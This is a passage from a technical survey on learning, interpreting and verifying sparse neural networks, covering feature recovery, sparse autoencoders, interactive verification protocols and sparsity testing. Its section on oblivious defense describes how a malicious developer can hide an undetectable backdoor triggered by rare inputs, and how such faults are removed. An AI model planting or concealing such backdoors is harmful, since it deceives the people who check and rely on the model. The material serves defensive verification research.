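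The low-degree algorithm can then learn the network from random samples. It needs a degree of order (k⁸W⁴·log⁴(ns) + k⁶B⁴·log s)/ε², where ε is the permitted mean squared error, and the time and number of samples are roughly n raised to that degree. For k = 1 and fixed W, B and ε, the exponent is a power of log(ns), so the time and number of samples are quasi-polynomial, which means they grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

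The theorem describes how the degree grows but gives no useful number for a small network. For 1,000 neurons on 100 bits, with k = W = B = 1, ε = 0.1 and the unstated constant set to 1, the formula gives a degree of almost two million, but no character on 100 bits has a degree above 100.

A much better algorithm for learning from samples is unlikely even at k = 1. A network can use one neuron for each setting of log₂s chosen bits, so that at most one neuron is ever active, and compute any function of those bits (a junta). Learning theorists conjecture that finding p relevant bits from random samples takes time n raised to a multiple of p. If they are right, the exponent must grow at least as fast as log s. The problem is harder without activation sparsity, because a network with n neurons can compute the parity of all n bits, which no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn.

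### When the inputs are not uniform

This result requires the uniform distribution. Awasthi and colleagues show how to hide a parity in a network that activates at most one neuron per input. The network receives 100 random bits together with the products of all pairs, 10,000 input bits in all. The parity of a chosen subset of the random bits depends only on the sum of the bits in that subset. The squared distance between this sum and any fixed number is a linear function of the bits and their products, so a single neuron can respond to one value of the sum and no other. The network computes the parity with one such neuron for each sum that corresponds to an even number of −1 bits.

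A network with about √n neurons can compute parities of √n bits when its n input bits come from this distribution. A learner that works only from averages therefore needs either a number of queries exponential in √n or exponentially precise averages. Gaussian elimination would still solve this example from noiseless samples. To cover all algorithms, the paper reduces learning with rounding to learning the same type of network. In learning with rounding, each sample gives a rounded inner product with a secret vector. If cryptographers are right that learning with rounding is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm learns networks with one active neuron per input under every distribution.

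Activation sparsity can still reduce the number of samples needed, even if no algorithm can process them quickly. Awasthi and colleagues prove that about ksn/ε² samples are enough for any distribution, whereas networks without the sparsity assumption need at least s²/ε². The first figure omits a logarithmic factor and a factor of (WR + B)², where R is the length of the longest input vector (√n for bits). Sparsity reduces the number of samples only when s is much larger than kn. With 1,000 input bits, a million neurons and k = 10, the reduction is about a factor of 100.

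In the proof, the number of samples depends on how well these networks can fit random labels. When at most k neurons are active on each sample, each neuron is active on only a small share of the samples, so the network fits random labels less well. The factor n comes from counting the sets of samples on which a neuron could be active, and the paper conjectures that it is unnecessary. For arbitrary distributions, the known algorithms for general one-layer ReLU networks take time of order (ns)ⁿ.

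### Recovering feature directions from queries

With query access, a checker can recover individual feature directions even if there are more of them than dimensions. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, considers functions of the form

f(x) = a₁σ₁(v₁·x) + … + aₙσₙ(vₙ·x),

where x is a vector of m real numbers and n now counts features. Each vᵢ is a feature direction of length 1, and v·x is the inner product, which measures how far x extends along v. Each σᵢ is a response function of that one number and may have almost any shape. Earlier query algorithms applied only to ReLU responses, which they located by their kinks.

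The theorem requires that no response function is steeper than a constant L, that no two directions are nearly parallel, and that any errors in the answers to queries are very small. Under these conditions, the algorithm recovers f to within a chosen accuracy on every x up to a chosen length, using a number of queries polynomial in m, n, L and the other parameters. Liu leaves the polynomial unspecified, so the theorem gives no query count for a particular network.

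Unlike the earlier results, this guarantee covers every input in a region. The AND of 20 bits shows how that is possible. Let t be minus the sum of the bits, with −1 as true, so that t is 20 if all the bits are true and at most 18 otherwise. Then ReLU(t − 18)/2 equals the AND, and it depends on a single direction. Random bit strings rarely make this function nonzero. But if the checker can submit any real numbers and draws them from a normal distribution with standard deviation 100, t exceeds 18 nearly half the time. The formula has to hold for those vectors too, even though they don't resemble real inputs.

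The algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which does for real-valued inputs what the expansion into characters does for bits. The transform writes a function as a combination of waves, each with a frequency vector that gives its direction and how fast it oscillates. A function that varies only along v is a combination of waves that vary only along v, so their frequency vectors lie on one line through the origin. The transform of the sum is therefore zero except on n lines, one for each feature. Liu multiplies f by a very wide bell curve to make the integrals finite, and this multiplication thickens each line into a narrow tube.

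The search adapts the Goldreich-Levin algorithm to this continuous space:

1. Choose a random set of perpendicular axes and divide the first two coordinates of frequency space into a fine grid.

2. For each grid cell, split the next coordinate into thin slices and estimate the Fourier weight in each.

3. Keep a well-separated set of the slices with substantial weight, and repeat until every coordinate is fixed. Each surviving point is close to one of the lines and so gives a direction vᵢ.

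4. Reconstruct each response function from the transform along its line.

The weight of a slice is again an average over pairs of queries. The two inputs in a pair differ by a random amount along the axes the search has already fixed and agree on the rest, just as pairs share their later bits in the search on bit strings. Because the axes are random, a cell that is not too close to the origin very probably meets at most one line, which keeps the number of candidates small.

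Linear responses are an exception. The function x₁/2 + x₂/2 could come from two features, one along each axis, or from a single feature along the diagonal, and no query can distinguish these. If all the responses are linear, the output depends only on the combined vector a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. In Fourier space, the weight of a linear response lies around the origin, where all the lines meet. The algorithm can still learn the linear part as a whole, and so recover f. Liu is optimistic about superposition because nonlinear responses make the directions identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions.

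To use the theorem, a checker must know the space in which f has this form and be able to submit vectors in that space. A language model takes text as input, but its feature directions are in the activation spaces of its layers. A developer can insert an arbitrary vector into a layer and record the effect, but a user with an ordinary text interface cannot. If the checker has only random samples, the known lower bounds for methods based on averages are exponential in the smaller of m and n, even for sums of ReLUs.

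### Reading features whose directions are known

Suppose the checker knows the feature directions and wants to read the features' values from one activation vector. The decoder in the earlier example, with two features in one dimension, was nonlinear. Shi and colleagues also work out the best linear decoder, which accounts for exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. This is because the activation is the difference of two independent features with equal variance, so each contributes half of its variance.

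Researchers often test whether a network represents a property by training a linear probe, a linear function that predicts the property from the activations. In this example, a linear probe would score poorly on a feature that a simple nonlinear decoder recovers almost perfectly.

When there are many features, the relevant theory is compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. Suppose a layer of m dimensions represents n features, at most k of which are active on any input. If the feature directions are suitable, an m of order k·log(n/k) is enough to recover every feature value exactly. A standard decoder is basis pursuit, which finds the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activations.

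Suitable directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means that the map from feature values to activations nearly preserves the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. If two different vectors of feature values, each with k active features, produced the same activations, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would map to zero, which the property rules out. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) quotes the condition that the squared length changes by a fraction less than √2 − 1, or about 41%. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability, but there is no general reason why a trained network's directions should.

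Linear decoders need a much wider layer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a width of order k²·log n is enough for one linear map to read every feature to within a fixed error, for every combination of k active features. It also shows that a width of order (k²/log k)·log(n/k) is necessary. Shi and colleagues add that this lower bound applies when k grows no faster than log n.

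The k² comes from interference between features. Among n random directions in m dimensions, overlaps can be as large as about √(log(n)/m), so the interference from k active features can add up to about k·√(log(n)/m) in the worst case. Keeping this sum below ε requires m to be about k²·log(n)/ε². Larger activations do not help, because they magnify the signal and the interference equally.

This limit holds for any choice of directions. The effect of each feature on the reading of every feature can be written as an n × n matrix. An accurate decoder makes this matrix close to the identity, with fewer than k off-diagonal entries above ε/k in any row. By Turán's theorem, some subset of about n/k features has no such entries between its members. The part of the matrix for this subset is so close to the identity that it must have a high rank, and its rank cannot exceed m.

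The table below gives the leading terms for a million features, without constants or the dependence on the permitted error.

| Active features | Sparse decoder: k·ln(n/k) | Linear decoder: k²·ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 345 |
| 10 | 115 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 5,526 |

Both widths are far below a million, and for a fixed k both grow only logarithmically with the number of features. The results cover every combination of k active features, including combinations that almost never occur. If a linear decoder only has to be accurate on average and the interfering terms have random signs, these terms partly cancel, so their sum grows as √k and the required width is closer to k·log n.

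### Discovering unknown features

The feature directions of a trained network are usually unknown. A researcher must infer both the directions and the feature values from a sample of activation vectors, a problem called dictionary learning. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder. Each entry in its dictionary is the weight vector of one hidden neuron and estimates one feature direction. But the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, which it can do even if the features are wrong.

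Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which three features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two share a dimension in opposite directions, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder that has correctly learned all three directions outputs the feature values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now appears weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. No decoder could do better without more information, because the true values and these wrong ones produce the same activation vector.

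For a simplified autoencoder without thresholds, Cui and colleagues prove that the features' true directions minimize the reconstruction error if the features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. Even then, the feature values the autoencoder computes can be smaller than the true values, or zero. It recovers the features fully, with a unique solution, only in the limit where each feature is almost never active and an input almost never has two active features.

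That limit requires extremely sparse data. If many features are active independently and at most 1% of inputs may have two or more active features, the average input can have only about 0.15 active features, and about 86% of inputs would have none. For less sparse data, the paper proposes giving less weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that mix several features.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a training algorithm can recover features from inputs in which several are active at once. In their model, the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors, and each input is a sum of s of them with equal coefficients. The algorithm controls how often each hidden neuron is active by adjusting its bias, a constant added to the neuron's weighted sum. It lowers the bias if the neuron is active too often and raises it if the neuron is hardly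 ever active. They prove that after a constant number of training steps, every feature direction matches some neuron's weights almost exactly, provided that the neurons' activation frequency is within a certain range. Roughly, the neurons must be active at least as often as a feature occurs, but not too much more often.

The theorem requires about n/pˢ hidden neurons. For s = 3, it also requires p to be below about n^(−2/3), which means at least on the order of n³ neurons, or a billion for 1,000 features. Far fewer can be enough in practice. In the paper's experiments with 128 synthetic features and s = 3, where n³ is about two million, autoencoders with 512 neurons recovered the features over a wide range of activation frequencies.

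Methods that fix the number of active hidden neurons in advance depend on choosing that number well. Chen and colleagues generated inputs with either 3 or 20 active features out of 128. An autoencoder restricted to 20 active neurons recovered 98.4% of the feature directions to a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, while one with 50 active neurons recovered 23.4%.

The theorems of Chen and Cui are compatible. Chen and colleagues prove that training finds the features' directions, while the shrinking in Cui's example changes the features' values on particular inputs, even if the directions are right. The models also differ, since opposite pairs of directions cancel exactly and random directions seldom do. A checker needs correct directions to know which features exist and correct values to know whether a feature is active on a given input.

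Training can also stop at a spurious minimum, where the learned dictionary is wrong. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyzes these minima. Shi and colleagues report that its analysis covers sparse autoencoders and related methods, and identifies mechanisms behind hidden neurons that are never active and behind absorption, in which one learned feature takes over part of another's role.

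### Recovering a few nonzero weights

If most of a network's weights are zero, a learner may be able to recover them all, and with them the network's behavior on every input, including rare ones. *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization* (Li, Wang and Ding, 2023) studies ReLU networks with p inputs and one hidden layer of r neurons, with at most s nonzero weights in that layer. The inputs are independent and Gaussian. Among all networks that fit the data, the learner picks the one whose hidden weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, as in basis pursuit. With noiseless data, the learner recovers the true weights exactly, apart from the order of the neurons, if the number of samples exceeds a constant times s³r¹³·log⁴(p/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

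The number of samples needed grows very slowly with the number of inputs, so a learner can find the few relevant inputs among many. But doubling the number of neurons, r, multiplies the number of samples by 8,192. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best solution to a nonconvex optimization problem, which can have local minima.

In *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025) avoid the nonconvex problem by listing every possible pattern of activation over the training set and searching for a sparse combination of patterns that fits the data. This works because a one-layer ReLU network's output is a linear function of suitably combined weights once we know which training inputs activate each neuron. Their algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly takes a step that reduces the error and then sets all but the largest weights to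 zero.

Listing the patterns takes a lot of computation. If each neuron has at most three nonzero weights, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 5 × 10¹⁴ patterns for 100 inputs and 1,000 training examples, so the experiments use a random subset. The lower bound in the paper's central lemma is positive only if the number of examples exceeds s⁴, where s is the number of nonzero weights. For 100 nonzero weights, that means more than 100 million examples.

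The proof also assumes that every neuron is active on at least a fixed fraction of the training data, and that any two neurons are active on clearly different parts of it. A neuron that responds only to a rare trigger violates the first condition. Liu's search can find such a neuron if it can query vectors that activate the neuron, but Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci's learner receives only random examples.

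The learning theorems of Awasthi, Li, and Fridovich-Keil and their colleagues all concern networks with a single hidden layer. Liu's sum has the same form, except that each neuron may have its own response function. The results on compressed sensing and sparse autoencoders can apply to any one layer of a deep network, but they cover only what that layer's activations represent, not what later layers compute from them.

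## Checking an untrusted model with few samples

The learning algorithms described so far often need more queries or computing time than a checker has. The checker may be able to leave that work to someone else, such as the company that sells the model, without having to trust the result. In this section, a feature is a Fourier character, inputs are uniformly random bits unless stated otherwise, and f gives the correct answer for each input. The untrusted party, called the prover, offers a model h that is supposed to predict f. The same methods work if f is a trained network and h is a short description of its behavior.

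### When checking is cheaper than learning

The number of random examples a checker needs to test the claimed error rate of h does not depend on how complicated h is. Learning a hypothesis with error ε takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Since d can be arbitrarily large, learning can require arbitrarily many times more examples than checking.

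In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out that this simple test is enough only if the checker knows that some function in the class fits f almost perfectly. Otherwise, a model with 15% error might be the best in its class or a very poor one. The checker can easily measure the error of h, but it also needs to know the smallest error any function in the class achieves.

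The earlier example on 100 bits shows the difficulty. There, χ_A has coefficient 0.6, χ_B has 0.3 and all others are at most 0.1 in size. If f takes only the values ±1, a character with coefficient c is wrong on a fraction (1 − c)/2 of inputs. A prover who offers χ_B can truthfully say that it is wrong on 35% of inputs. The checker can confirm this figure from a few thousand samples and still not know that χ_A is wrong on only 20%.

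PAC verification, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, is a protocol for this harder case. The checker and the prover exchange messages, and at the end the checker either outputs a hypothesis or rejects. Let opt be the smallest error of any function in the class. The protocol must satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: if the prover is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the checker outputs a hypothesis with error at most opt + ε.

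- Soundness: whatever the prover does, and however much computing power it has, the probability that the checker outputs a hypothesis with error above opt + ε is at most δ.

A dishonest prover can therefore make the checker reject, but it can rarely make the checker accept a bad model. The protocol is useful if the checker needs fewer examples than a learner would, or if it needs only random examples when a learner would need queries.

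### A protocol with a known total

In the simplest protocol for sparse functions, the prover names the heavy characters and the checker measures them. Suppose the checker knows in advance that one or two characters have coefficients above 0.1 and that their weights add up to 0.45, as in the example. The protocol is then:

1. The prover sends a list of at most two characters.

2. The checker draws about 30,000 new random examples and estimates the coefficient of each listed character. With 99% probability, both estimates are within 0.02 of the true values.

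3. The checker squares the estimates, adds them, and rejects if the sum is below 0.40.

4. Otherwise it outputs the listed character with the largest estimate, or the sign of the estimated sum if it wants a predictor that uses both.

If the prover is honest, the sum is at least 0.58² + 0.28², or about 0.415, and the checker accepts. If the prover replaces χ_B with another character, the sum is at most 0.62² + 0.12², or about 0.399, and the checker rejects. Leaving out χ_A lowers the sum much further. Lying about the size of a coefficient does not help the prover, because the checker never uses the prover's figures. The number of samples the checker needs does not depend on the length of the input, although the prover may have needed millions of queries to find the two characters.

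The error bound in step 2 holds only because the prover commits to the list before the checker draws the examples. A prover who already knew the examples could search the 2¹⁰⁰ characters for one that happened to fit them.

The checker also needs to know the total squared weight of the heavy characters. Suppose another function also has coefficient 0.6 on χ_A, but spreads the rest of its weight over a huge number of characters with tiny coefficients. An honest prover would name only χ_A, and the squared coefficients on its list would sum to about 0.36. A dishonest prover who hides χ_B in the original example produces the same list and the same sum. Estimating the average of f(x)² does not help, since it is 1 for both functions. It would help only if the checker knew that f had no tiny coefficients, because the squared coefficients of the heavy characters would then sum to that average.

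Random labels make the problem worse. If the same input can receive different labels, the relevant function is the average label for each input, and its total weight is usually below 1. The checker would have to see the same input twice to estimate that total directly, which takes about 2⁵⁰ random draws for 100-bit inputs.

*Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* (Caro, Hinsche and colleagues, 2023) relies on a promise of this general kind about the distribution of labeled examples. The prover has a quantum computer and quantum data, where each example is a superposition of all the inputs with their labels. By measuring such an example, the prover can draw a character at random with probability close to its weight, so a character with weight 0.36 soon turns up. The checker has only an ordinary computer and ordinary random examples. For distributions covered by the promise, it can still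 verify the best single character, or a sparse predictor with error at most about 2·opt.

Caro and colleagues prove that if noisy parity is hard, the first of these tasks remains hard for an ordinary learner even under the promise, so the prover's help matters. They also show that the set of promised distributions cannot be made meaningfully larger without making the checker significantly less efficient.

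### Questions with hidden known answers

A checker doesn't need the promise if it asks the prover to answer queries instead of supplying a finished list. Goldwasser and colleagues designed such a protocol for Fourier-sparse functions. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes how it works. The checker runs the Goldreich-Levin search and sends the queries to the prover, mixed with some inputs whose labels it already knows from its own random examples. The prover cannot tell which inputs these are, so it risks being caught whenever it lies. The protocol still needs a number of samples polynomial in the input length n, because the search has to go through all n bits.

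*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* removes the dependence on n. The checker doesn't search for the heavy characters. It measures how large they are without finding out which they are, and then asks the prover to name them. If the checker can make queries, the steps are:

1. Draw s random bit strings and use them to sort all 2ⁿ characters into 2ˢ buckets. A character's bucket depends on its value (+1 or −1) on each of the s strings.

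2. Estimate the largest coefficient in each bucket.

3. Ask the prover for the heavy characters.

4. Work out the bucket of each named character and estimate its coefficient. Reject if a named character falls well short of the largest coefficient in its bucket, or if a bucket with a large coefficient has no named character.

Two different characters share a bucket with probability 2⁻ˢ. At most 100 characters can have coefficients of size 0.1 or more, so there are at most 4,950 pairs of them. With s = 20, there are about a million buckets, and the chance that at least one of these pairs shares a bucket is below 0.5%.

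The paper bases step 2 on the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients in a bucket, because a sum of squares can't distinguish one large coefficient from many small ones. For example, one coefficient of 0.3 and 900 coefficients of 0.01 both give a sum of squares of 0.09. The sum of fourth powers is 0.0081 for the single coefficient and 0.000009 for the 900, and taking fourth roots gives 0.3 and about 0.05. The checker can estimate the sum of fourth powers by querying f on groups of four inputs. In each group, three inputs are random, and the fourth is the product of those three multiplied by a random product of the s strings from step 1.

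To replace these queries with random examples, the checker again asks the prover for the answers. Each of the four inputs is uniformly random on its own, so the checker can put one of its own examples in any position and choose the rest to match. The prover sees only a list of queries that each look random.

With Q queries per round and one hidden example, a prover that gives a single wrong answer goes undetected with probability 1 − 1/Q. If Q is 1,000 and the prover gives one wrong answer in every round, it takes about 3,000 rounds to catch it with 95% probability. According to the paper, the method needs on the order of Q² random examples overall. The checker must choose all its queries in advance, because the hidden example has to fit with the others.

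### Juntas, circuits and unlimited provers

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* gives protocols for several classes. All but the last assume uniform inputs.

| What the checker wants | What the checker uses | What the honest prover does |
|---|---|---|
| The t largest characters, to within ε | A number of random examples polynomial in t/ε | Runs a search with queries |
| The best k-junta | 2ᵏ random examples, times a polynomial in k/ε | Learns from about (k2ᵏ/ε²)·log n random examples |
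| A good approximation to the best constant-depth circuit with parity gates | Quasi-polynomially many random examples | Runs a quasi-polynomial learner with queries |
| The best function in any class | On the order of 1/ε labeled examples | Searches the entire class |

For a fixed k, the amount of data the checker needs in the junta protocol does not depend on the number of input bits. The checker starts with a test of whether f is within a given distance of some k-junta, and repeats it in a binary search to estimate the smallest error that any k-junta achieves. It then measures the error of the junta that the prover offers and compares it with this estimate, a comparison it lacked when a prover offered χ_B alone.

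The result for circuits matters because, as noted earlier, a query-free version of the known learner would give a much faster algorithm for noisy parity. A checker with a prover needs only random examples and doesn't have to solve that problem, since the prover supplies the answers to the queries. But the guarantee is weaker than in the other rows, because the error may be as large as opt times some power of log n. If that factor were (log₂n)², it would be about 44 for 100 bits. When the best possible error is 1%, the guarantee would then be an error of at most about 44%, close to the 50% of random guessing.

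The last row covers every function that a polynomial-size circuit can compute, under any distribution of inputs. The prover tries every hypothesis to find the one with the smallest error on a sample, then uses a general method for delegated computation to prove that it did so correctly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class, even with queries and uniform inputs, so an honest prover would need unrealistic computing power. The paper concludes that the problem becomes trivial if the honest prover can have unlimited computing power. Useful protocols have to be doubly efficient, meaning that both the checker and the honest prover run in a reasonable time. A dishonest prover may still have unlimited computing power, because soundness has to hold against any attack.

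### Lower bounds and newer protocols

Checking doesn't always take fewer samples than learning, even with a prover's help. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which the checker needs as many samples as a learner, up to a logarithmic factor. They also give a class for which a single message from the prover lets the checker use roughly the square root of the number of samples a learner needs.

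*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites a lower bound on the order of √d/ε² samples for a checker that must handle every distribution of inputs and labels. This is consistent with the 1/ε for unlimited provers, because that result assumes each input has one fixed label, while the lower bound allows labels to be random.

Bun and colleagues also give protocols that save samples under any distribution. The prover sends its hypothesis and a complete description of the distribution of labeled examples. The checker uses its own samples to test whether the description is accurate enough that every function in the class has nearly the same error under the described distribution as under the real one. It can then calculate opt from the description without more samples. When the functions are unions of k intervals on a line, this takes on the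 order of √k/ε² samples, which matches the lower bound. A learner's requirement grows in proportion to k, and for k = 10,000, √k is only 100. The disadvantage is that the description can be very long, with as many as 2¹⁰⁰ entries for 100-bit inputs. Bun and colleagues count only samples and do not try to keep the messages short.

The same idea helps test the assumption that inputs are uniform. Testing whether 100-bit inputs are uniform in every respect takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ samples. Bun and colleagues test only whether any function in a chosen class could detect a difference from uniform, for which d/ε² samples are enough. For example, a checker who cares only about small decision trees can ignore differences that no small tree detects.

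All these protocols require the prover to be available and perhaps to answer new questions for each checker. Ngo and Kim propose a certificate that the learner publishes once and anyone can check against their own data. It applies to algorithms that work from averages, like those in the statistical query model. Gradient descent is an example, because each step needs only the average gradient. Such an algorithm chooses each question after seeing earlier answers, so if it reuses the same data, it can fit chance patterns in the sample. The best methods for avoiding this need samples roughly in proportion to √k for k questions.

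The certificate is the list of answers. A user who has it can work out all k questions before looking at any data, and then check all the answers on the same set of samples. At 95% confidence, checking 10,000 answers to within 0.01 takes about 64,500 samples, three and a half times as many as checking one. If the user's data differ from the learner's in a way that affects the answers, the check fails, so acceptance means the model is valid for the user's own distribution. The user saves data but not computing time, because working out the questions means running the algorithm again. The method does not cover the Goldreich-Levin search, which needs the value of f on chosen inputs and not only averages over the data.

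Spot checks can reduce the amount of computation in some tasks. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) concerns estimates of how much each training example influenced a model. The checker asks the prover to carry out the evaluations that take the most computation, then repeats a small random subset of them. The final estimate is robust to a few undetected errors. The checker's computation falls from the order of 1/ε³ to 1/ε², or by a factor of about 100 when ε is 1%.

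A checker still needs data even with a second prover whose interests oppose the first's. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a checker who uses two provers to choose the better of two hypotheses about a function f. If the checker has only labeled samples, it needs on the order of 1/η of them for some classes, where η is the permitted error. When f equals one of the hypotheses, a dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if f equaled the other. The checker can't tell which prover is lying until it draws an input on which the two hypotheses differ.

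### Removing faults without detecting them

PAC verification ensures that a model's average error is close to the best possible, but a malicious developer can hide a fault in the small share of inputs where this guarantee allows errors. Cryptographers have shown that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore remove faults without trying to detect them.

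Their method for sparse functions takes the list of characters from the suspect model and everything else from trusted data. Suppose f has values ±1 and every nonzero coefficient of f is at least τ in size. Suppose also that the suspect model h disagrees with f on at most a fraction τ²/64 of inputs. The mean squared difference between h and f is then at most τ²/16, since each disagreement contributes 4. By Parseval's identity, the squared differences between their coefficients add up to the same amount, so no coefficient of h differs from that of f by more than τ/4. The defender then proceeds as follows:

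1. Run the Goldreich-Levin search on h with a threshold of 3τ/4. Every character that f uses has a coefficient of at least 3τ/4 in h, so the search finds it. Every other character has a coefficient of at most τ/4, which is too small for the search to list. The list is therefore exactly the set of characters in f, whatever the attacker did.

2. Estimate the coefficients of the listed characters from random inputs with trusted labels.

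3. Build a new model from these estimates and discard h.

Suppose a function f depends on three of its 100 input bits. Its coefficients are multiples of 1/4, so τ is 1/4 and h may be wrong on up to one input in 1,024. An attacker could make h give the wrong answer whenever 20 other bits are all −1, which happens about once in a million random inputs. Random testing would probably miss this fault. The search lists only characters made from the three relevant bits, so the new model does not depend on the other 20 and does not have the fault.

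The security definition in *Oblivious Defense* requires this independence. The new model must have essentially the same probability distribution as one the defender would have obtained from a clean source, so the attacker's choice of h has almost no effect on the result.

The sparsity assumption applies to the true labels, not to the suspect model. h can be any function with a limited error rate, which the defender can check on trusted examples. The defender usually has to assume, without checking, that the labels are sparse. If this is only approximately true, the method may also remove correct behavior, because it treats a rare legitimate exception the same way as a rare fault. For example, if the right answer changes when those 20 bits are all −1, the new model will be wrong on exactly those inputs.

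The method saves little for small juntas. A learner can recover a function of degree 3 on 100 bits from about 2,000 trusted labels, as calculated earlier, while confirming that h is wrong on at most one input in 1,024 takes about 3,000. The method is more useful for functions of degree about log₂n, because the search is much faster than any known way of learning them from random samples. But the coefficients of these functions can be so small that, for 100 bits and the constants used here, h would have to be wrong on at most about one input in 160,000.

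A defender who needs a trustworthy answer on only one input x can get it without rebuilding the model. If f is a single character, then f(x) = f(xy)·f(y) for every y, where xy is the bit-by-bit product. The defender can pick y at random, query h on xy and y, and multiply the answers. Each query is uniformly random on its own, so an attacker who has corrupted 1% of inputs spoils the result at most 2% of the time, even if x is corrupted. A majority vote over repeated trials makes the chance of a wrong answer negligible.

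*Oblivious Defense* extends this idea to real-valued inputs in a bounded convex region, with labels close to a linear function. The defender picks two random points on a line through x, queries h on both, fits a straight line to the two answers, and extends it to x. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries does not depend on the dimension n, and the defender needs no labeled data. However, the extrapolation magnifies small errors in h by a factor proportional to n. The points must also be spread over the whole region. Randomized smoothing, a common defense against small changes to an input, queries the model only near x, where an attacker could have corrupted every answer.

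Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no secure method of this type works for all distributions. Every method described here infers the answer on one input from answers on others. If an input's correct label is unrelated to any other label, the defender cannot correct a fault there without knowing that label.

### Testing sparsity itself

Since so much depends on sparsity, a checker would like to test it before looking for the characters. Ghosh, in *What’s Behind the Oracle?*, presents results from papers published in 2025 and 2026 on how many queries this takes. If the average of f(x)² is 1, the smallest mean squared difference between f and any function with s characters is 1 minus the combined weight of the s largest characters. The tester therefore only needs to estimate that combined weight:

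1. Draw a random input a and t random inputs r₁, …, r_t, where t is on the order of log(s/ε).

2. Consider only the inputs that are products of a with some of the r's. There are at most 2ᵗ of them, and on these inputs f behaves like a function of t bits.

3. Estimate all the Fourier coefficients of this smaller function.

4. Accept if the s largest squared estimates add up to enough.

The method works because each coefficient of the smaller function is the sum, with random signs, of the coefficients in one bucket of characters. The buckets are formed as in the protocol above. Large coefficients probably fall into different buckets, and the small ones in a bucket mostly cancel out.

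The test takes on the order of s/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of input length. For s = 20 and ε = 1%, s/ε² is 200,000, compared with roughly ten million for the full Goldreich-Levin search on 100 bits. Both figures leave out constants. A checker with query access can therefore measure the total that the simple protocol had to assume, then use that protocol to verify the prover's list.

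Estimating the largest coefficient to within τ, without identifying its character, takes on the order of 1/τ² queries, up to a logarithmic factor, and Ghosh reports a matching lower bound. For finding the character with Goldreich-Levin, Ghosh gives n/τ³ queries, and he lists as an open problem whether a search could find it with n/τ².

It is harder to test whether a ±1-valued function is close to one with exactly s nonzero coefficients, where distance is the fraction of inputs on which the two differ. The tester has to rule out a long tail of tiny coefficients as well as confirm that a few large ones exist. The best known test needs about s⁴ queries, down from s¹⁴, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For s = 20, s¹⁴ is about 10¹⁸ and s⁴ is 160,000.

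Ghosh and his coauthors prove that, for both notions of distance, any tester needs at least on the order of s queries, even if it chooses each query after seeing earlier answers. A network on 100 bits whose output depends on a million characters would still count as extremely sparse, but a checker would need on the order of a million queries to confirm that it is that sparse.

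## Why depth and rare inputs weaken the guarantees

The protocols and tests above work well only if the output as a whole has few heavy characters. A deep network computes its output in many steps, and the output may not be sparse even if every step is. In this section, a feature is again a Fourier character, and inputs are uniformly random bits unless stated otherwise.

### A majority of majorities

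The majority of three bits is a sparse function:

MAJ(a, b, c) = a/2 + b/2 + c/2 − abc/2.

The majority function on three bits has four coefficients of size 1/2. Applying it to each of three groups of three bits, and then to the three results, gives a function of nine bits. Ten levels of this construction give a function of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 bits, in which every gate has the same four-term expansion.

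Substituting the expansions of the three smaller functions into the formula gives the coefficients of the output. A character from a single group has half the coefficient it had in its smaller function. A product of three characters, one from each group, has half the product of their coefficients, which is smaller still. The largest coefficient therefore halves at every level and is 1/1024 after ten levels.

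The number of characters grows very quickly with depth, from 4 after one level to 76 after two, 439,204 after three and about 8 × 10¹⁶ after four. After ten levels, only 78,732 characters have coefficients of the maximum size, and together they carry 7.5% of the weight. Since no character has a weight above 1/1024², a list that carries 90% of the weight needs at least 940,000 characters, and it needs far more in practice because most of them have less than the maximum weight.

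Estimating even one of the largest coefficients to within half its size, at 99% confidence, takes about 44 million samples. This follows from the earlier formula, N = (2/t²)·ln(2/δ), with a maximum error of t = 1/2048 and δ = 0.01.

The low-degree algorithm does not help either. Each of the four terms at the top gate has weight 1/4, so if a character is drawn at random with probability equal to its weight, the draw follows one input with probability 3/4 and all three with probability 1/4. The same choice recurs at every gate the draw reaches, so the number of branches grows by an average factor of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5 per level. After ten levels the average degree is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and there are about 10¹⁹⁸ characters of 58 bits.

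### How errors grow

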